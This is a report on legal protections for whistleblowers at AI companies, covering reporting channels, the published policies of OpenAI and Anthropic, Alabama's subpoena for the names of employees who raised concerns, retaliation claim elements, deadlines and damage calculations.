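| Anonymous internal line | Compliance staff, who can pass the report upwards | Nobody, unless the details give her away | As for a manager, but she must prove that the report was hers |
| Board | Directors, who can overrule executives | Directors and probably the company's lawyers | Probably as for a manager |
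| Federal regulator | The agency, which can demand records and sue | Agency staff, and sometimes a court | Strong for securities violations reported to the SEC, uneven elsewhere |
| State attorney general | The attorney general, by subpoena or lawsuit | The office's staff, and perhaps the company later | Yes in California and New York, no under Sarbanes-Oxley |
| Congress | Members can publicise a danger, and committees can issue subpoenas | The member's staff | Yes under Sarbanes-Oxley, sometimes under state law |
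| Press | Nobody directly | The reporter, who may keep it secret | Rarely |
| Public resignation | Nobody directly | Everyone | Almost never, because she has ended the job herself |

The last column assumes that the report has the right content, which under most of these laws means a suspected violation.

The manager is the fastest route. In June, the engineer's manager could perhaps have stopped the tests within an hour, which no regulator could have done, but he may also have approved them. An employee at OpenAI can also write to its directors. When California and Delaware allowed the company to restructure, it agreed that directors would consider only its mission when deciding on safety and security, according to Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026). The directors should therefore weigh the employee's report without regard to profit.

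Confidentiality outside the company depends on who receives the report. Federal law generally requires the SEC to protect a whistleblower's identity, and a whistleblower who reports anonymously through a lawyer can still claim an award. California's constitution protects journalists from contempt if they refuse to name a source, but no federal statute gives them that protection.

Most people report internally first. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) says that internal reports came first in 75% of successful SEC cases in 2021 and in 95% of the retaliation cases the agency documented. The two figures probably describe different groups, because one counts successful tips and the other counts disputes. If they described the same people, internal reporters would be about six times as likely as others to suffer retaliation. Much of the gap between the percentages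 may also be because an employer can't punish a whistleblower it doesn't know about. The figures are a good argument for anonymity but weaker evidence that company channels are themselves dangerous.

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, also favour anonymous reporting, along with legal protection and financial rewards. Their cases come from 15 industries and run from 1978 to 2020. All 30 people studied spoke up, so the cases can't show directly what would have persuaded people who stayed silent to report.

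### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Huamani (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he was resigning because his employer and its competitors were not developing AI responsibly. His post had over 115 million views by the next day. According to Curi, Coxon told Axios that he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. He no longer gained from a higher valuation of Anthropic, but he still held equity in OpenAI, his former employer.

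Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that lawmakers who demanded information from OpenAI two days after the resignation also appeared to be responding to Coxon. The break-in itself gave them reason to act, so his influence is hard to measure.

Coxon gave officials little to investigate. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he feared what the pressure to race would lead to. This was a prediction about the industry, with no records for investigators to subpoena. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives months before the attack reached far fewer people, but their emails are dated evidence of a specific warning.

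Whistleblower law would not have done much for him either. He reported no violation, none of the statutes counts X as a recipient of protected reports, and the company did not dismiss him. An employee who resigns can sometimes sue as if the company had dismissed her, but only if it made her working conditions so intolerable that a reasonable person would have left.

### What the companies promise

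Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published a dedicated whistleblowing policy by late January 2026, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published nothing or only fragments. When AIWI campaigned for companies to publish their policies, an unnamed company sent it a cease-and-desist letter, The Information reports.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, scored the companies' arrangements in November 2025. These are some of the marks out of 10 from its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025).

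| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Staff can easily find the policy | 10 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Anonymous two-way reporting | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Explicit ban on retaliation, with examples | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection for reporting broken safety commitments | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Acknowledgement within seven days | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
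| Right to appeal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Outsiders can't check all of this. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) reports that xAI, in response to the institute's survey, said it had a policy but kept it private. The marks also predate the current policies of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Anthropic's policy, published in December 2025, covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of powerful models. It leaves other misconduct to policies that were still private. Anonymous reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. AIWI welcomed a promise of internal and external reviews, though the policy doesn't specify what the reviewers will measure. Sending reports to an executive may get a technical problem fixed quickly, but it is awkward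 for an employee who thinks the leadership as a whole is taking too much risk.

OpenAI expanded its policy on raising concerns from three pages to 13 in January. Compliance staff now manage the reporting channels, which previously ran through the legal team. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised the earlier arrangement, since the legal team would also defend the company in a dispute. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) allows staff to report to an outside authority at any time without telling the company. OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days, normally gives an update within 30, and may check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing a case.

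Under this policy, the engineer's wording would affect how her report is handled. If she reported misconduct, such as an intentional breach of a safety policy, an investigator would collect documents and interview people. If she raised an "AI Safety Concern", Compliance would review with experts whether the right people were making the decision with enough information. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. Her June email about an open server reads more like an AI Safety Concern, so it might leave much less documentation.

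The policy lists failing to keep records under a legal hold as misconduct, so an employee can report a deletion timer that is still running. It also lists media leaks and taking documents outside OpenAI's systems as misconduct "unless protected by law". Only an appendix for the European Union describes when the law may protect someone who goes to the press. The Future of Life Institute had given OpenAI 10 for protecting responsible disclosures to the media, but the new text would not justify that score for American staff.

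AIWI judged that OpenAI had at least partly adopted eight of its 13 recommendations. It found no commitment to give monthly updates to the person who reported or quarterly reports to directors, both of which SB 53 requires. AIWI also took the fact that the anonymous line is open to everyone as a sign that OpenAI treats all its employees as covered by SB 53. That inference is generous, since a company can open a hotline to its whole staff without conceding that the law covers them all.

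AIWI warns that such policies create enforceable rights only if they expressly say so. They can still help in court, because judges often treat a company's departure from its own procedures as a sign that its stated reason for a dismissal is false. OpenAI's definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management", the terms an employer would use to defend a dismissal.

### Alabama's list of names

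A state government, like a company, can expose a whistleblower. Request 8 of Alabama's August subpoena orders OpenAI to identify all employees, officers and agents who have ever complained or raised concerns about whether its model tests were safe or secure. OpenAI must give each person's name, home or business address, telephone number, email address and relationship to the company. Request 9 asks for all documents about those concerns.

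The state has good reasons to want this. Its investigators could interview witnesses without relying on managers to suggest them, and the warnings would help show what OpenAI knew before July. The company must also swear that its answer is complete, so if an employee produced a warning missing from the list, OpenAI would have to explain the omission.

But the request has no start date and isn't limited to the July intrusion. Raising concerns about tests is part of a safety researcher's job, so a complete answer might include much of the safety staff. A list that long would make it harder to identify both the two people who emailed executives and the witnesses Alabama most needs.

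The list puts staff at risk even before OpenAI hands it over, because someone there has to gather scattered complaints, some of them confidential, into one file. The Alabama Attorney General's Office did not promise in the subpoena to keep the names secret. The subpoena's production rules also forbid redacting anything except privileged material, so OpenAI could not simply black out names. The list might later reach other states or the opposing side in a lawsuit.

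Staff who used the anonymous line are safer, because OpenAI says it has no access to data that would reveal who they are. But Alabama's instructions require a company that doesn't know an answer to name whoever does. If the outside firm that runs the line keeps identifying data, that requirement could lead the state to the firm.

A company can expose a whistleblower while preserving evidence, as happened to Anthony Menendez. He worked in accounting at Halliburton, an oil-services company, and reported suspected violations to the SEC. After the agency told Halliburton to preserve documents, the company emailed his colleagues to tell them to keep the documents, and named him as the source of the allegations. Colleagues began to avoid him. In *Halliburton v. Administrative Review Board* (2014), a federal appeals court held that revealing his identity was itself retaliation under Sarbanes-Oxley,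 and upheld an award of $30,000. OpenAI could run a similar risk if it circulated Alabama's list among managers who didn't need to see it.

Several safeguards would protect employees' identities and still give the state most of what it needs. OpenAI could ask Alabama to limit the request to tests connected with the intrusion, and to accept job titles and code numbers first, with names only for the witnesses the state's investigators choose. An outside law firm could compile the list and keep the key matching codes to names from managers. The attorney general could agree in writing to restrict who sees the names, or a court could order it. OpenAI already promises to warn its European staff, where the law allows, before it discloses their identities. Extending that promise to American staff would give them time to find a lawyer.

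The list could also protect the people on it, because a company that has sworn that an employee raised a concern can hardly claim later that it didn't know about it.

### The parts of a retaliation claim

Suppose the engineer's employer dismisses her on 1 October for poor performance. She first has to show that she made a protected report. The June email may not qualify, but her late July report to the FBI very likely does in California. An employer may also object that a safety researcher's warnings were just part of her job. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) points out that states protect such "duty speech" inconsistently.

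She then has to show that the employer knew of the report, or at least suspected it. Her manager received the June email but may not have known that she contacted the FBI. If the head of her department made the decision without knowing about either, she can still argue that a manager who did know pushed for it.

An adverse action is easy to prove if the company dismisses the whistleblower. It is harder to prove if she keeps her job but loses a share grant or access to the computing power her research needs. US courts often ask whether the employer's action would discourage a reasonable employee from reporting.

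Causation is usually the hardest part to prove, and the main laws make it easier for employees. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an employee need only prove, on the balance of probabilities, that her report was a contributing factor, meaning that it played some part in the employer's decision. The employer can then win only by proving with "clear and convincing" evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have done the same if she had stayed silent. Showing that it could lawfully have dismissed her is not enough.

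Trevor Murray, who wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS, told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant it. UBS dismissed him in 2012. A jury awarded him about $900,000, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because the judge had not told jurors that Murray must prove retaliatory intent. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that he did not have to, since a manager can treat whistleblowers worse for speaking up without bearing them any ill will.

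The appeals court overturned the verdict again in 2025, by two votes to one, leaving Murray without a final award thirteen years after his dismissal. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that tended to affect the decision. The majority thought this was too loose, because the report must actually have affected it.

### Burdens, deadlines and arbitration

| Law | Employee's burden on causation | Employer's defence | Deadline | Can the employer force arbitration? |
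|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Contributing factor | Clear and convincing evidence | 180 days to complain to the Labor Department | No |
| Dodd-Frank | Unsettled, often a stricter test | Depends on the test | Six years, or three from learning the key facts | Often |
| California, section 1102.5 | Contributing factor | Clear and convincing evidence | Generally three years to sue | Often |
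| SB 53 | Contributing factor | Clear and convincing evidence | None stated, probably three years | It contains no ban |
| S. 1792 (a bill) | Contributing factor at the Labor Department, not stated for court | Clear and convincing evidence at the department, not stated for court | 90 days to complain, with separate limits for a lawsuit | No |

An employee dismissed on 1 October 2026 would have until 30 March 2027 to file a complaint under Sarbanes-Oxley. If S. 1792 had been in force, her deadline for a complaint under that bill would be 30 December 2026.

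Since 2024, a neighbouring section of California's Labor Code has also let employees rely on a presumption of retaliation when their employer acts against them within 90 days of protected activity. The company dismissed the engineer about two months after she spoke to the FBI, so it would have to rebut the presumption. SB 53 has no such presumption, but it lets a covered employee ask a judge for a temporary order while her case continues, which could keep her in her job.

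The weaker protection against arbitration can matter as much as the burden of proof. Arbitration is private, usually involves less exchange of evidence than court, and allows only very limited appeals. Murray had also sued under Dodd-Frank, but a judge sent that claim to arbitration in 2014. He could take his case to a jury only because Sarbanes-Oxley bans forced arbitration.

S. 1792, a U.S. Senate bill, applies the contributing-factor test to complaints "filed with the Secretary of Labor" but sets no test for cases that later go to court. Sarbanes-Oxley applies the test to both. Under S. 1792, an employer would argue that an AI whistleblower in court must prove she would have kept her job if she had not made the report. Adding a sentence that applies the contributing-factor test in court would prevent this dispute.

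### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

In early January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president for product policy. She had opposed the "adult mode" that Sam Altman announced the previous October, which would allow sexual content in ChatGPT, and had raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said she had committed sex discrimination against a male employee. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* that Beiermeister denies discriminating against anyone. According to TechSpot, the company denies that her dismissal was related to issues she had raised.

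Both accounts fit the public facts. OpenAI dismissed her within weeks of her objections, and such timing often supports a retaliation claim. But she had been on leave just before, and a complaint by a colleague is an ordinary reason to investigate someone. An employer can't ignore such a complaint just because the accused person has criticised a product. It may also have to keep the details private, so outsiders can't judge whether they are true.

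To decide between the two explanations, a court would want to know when the colleague first complained and whether anyone encouraged him to. It would also look at who made the decision and whether that person had clashed with Beiermeister over the launch. It would be especially useful to know how OpenAI had treated other executives accused of similar conduct. If it had warned them and kept them on, its explanation would look much weaker.

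Sayidali and colleagues write that almost no one can prove that the dismissal was retaliation, which is true of outsiders. In a California court, however, the dismissed employee would first have to show that her objections were a protected report, and it is doubtful that they were. If she succeeded, she would need to prove only that her objections contributed to the decision, and OpenAI would then need strong evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. No lawsuit over the dismissal appears to be public.

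### What a successful claim is worth

Suppose an employee earned $500,000 a year, spent 18 months without work and forfeited $2 million in unvested equity. Assume too that she had no other income, that all the equity would have vested in those 18 months, and that its value stayed the same. Her lost salary is:

$500,000 × 1.5 = $750,000

The total depends heavily on whether the court compensates her for the equity and whether it doubles that part of the award. No statute in the table mentions forfeited shares, although AIWI notes that courts have made some employees whole for lost equity.

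| Law | Salary only | Salary and equity |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | $750,000 | $2.75 million |
| Dodd-Frank | $1.5 million | $5.5 million, if equity counts as back pay |
| California, section 1102.5, with its maximum $10,000 penalty | $760,000 | $2.76 million |
| SB 53, if a court awards ordinary damages | $750,000 | $2.75 million |
| S. 1792 (a bill) | $1.5 million | $3.5 million, or $5.5 million if equity counts as back pay |

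Dodd-Frank and S. 1792 double back pay. S. 1792 also allows compensatory damages, so a court that refused to treat shares as pay could still award their value once, for a total of $1.5 million plus $2 million. SB 53 mentions legal fees and court orders but sets no formula for damages, so its row is the least certain.

The figures leave out interest, taxes, legal fees and compensation for distress. In California, an employee can often add a claim that her dismissal violated public policy. A jury may then award punitive damages, which could exceed every figure in the table, if the company acted with malice, oppression or fraud.

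Slower vesting would reduce the totals considerably. If the $2 million vested evenly over four years, only $750,000 would have vested in 18 months, and the full award would fall to $1.5 million under Sarbanes-Oxley and $3 million under Dodd-Frank. If she got her job and her share grant back, she could still earn the other $1.25 million by staying. Courts would also normally subtract anything she earned elsewhere, or could have earned with reasonable effort, from the award.

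Dodd-Frank's larger award would be out of the engineer's reach, because she never wrote to the SEC.

### How the records decide the case

The engineer's June email establishes what she reported and when. Proof that anyone retaliated against her for it is more likely to be in the human resources system, which may record when her manager first asked about dismissing her. If he asked in May, the company has a strong defence. If he asked the morning after learning that she had spoken to the FBI, the company's claim of poor performance is hard to believe.

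Saved versions of her performance review could be just as important. Suppose an early June draft praises her work and a September version calls her difficult. The manager may have an innocent explanation, such as a project that failed in August, but he would need records of that project to support it. Reviews of her colleagues would show whether the company kept others with the same rating.

A litigation hold for the July intrusion may not cover personnel files, pay records or the share ledger, because the lawyers who wrote it were thinking about agents and servers. The company has a separate duty to keep those records once it can reasonably expect the whistleblower to sue. That point may come before her dismissal, if managers are already discussing how she might react. Her lawyer can remove any doubt by sending a preservation demand that names the files.

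The company may claim that its internal investigation is privileged, and AIWI notes that OpenAI's policy doesn't assure staff that it won't. But an employer that defends a dismissal by citing a thorough investigation usually has to let the employee see it, because US courts rarely allow a party to rely on a document while withholding it.

Missing records hurt whichever side needed them. The engineer may be unable to prove that the department head knew of her report if the only evidence was a chat that deleted itself after 30 days, unless a judge penalises the company for the deletion. If the missing file would have shown that her dismissal was already planned in May, the company may lose even without a penalty, because it has to prove its defence by clear and convincing evidence.
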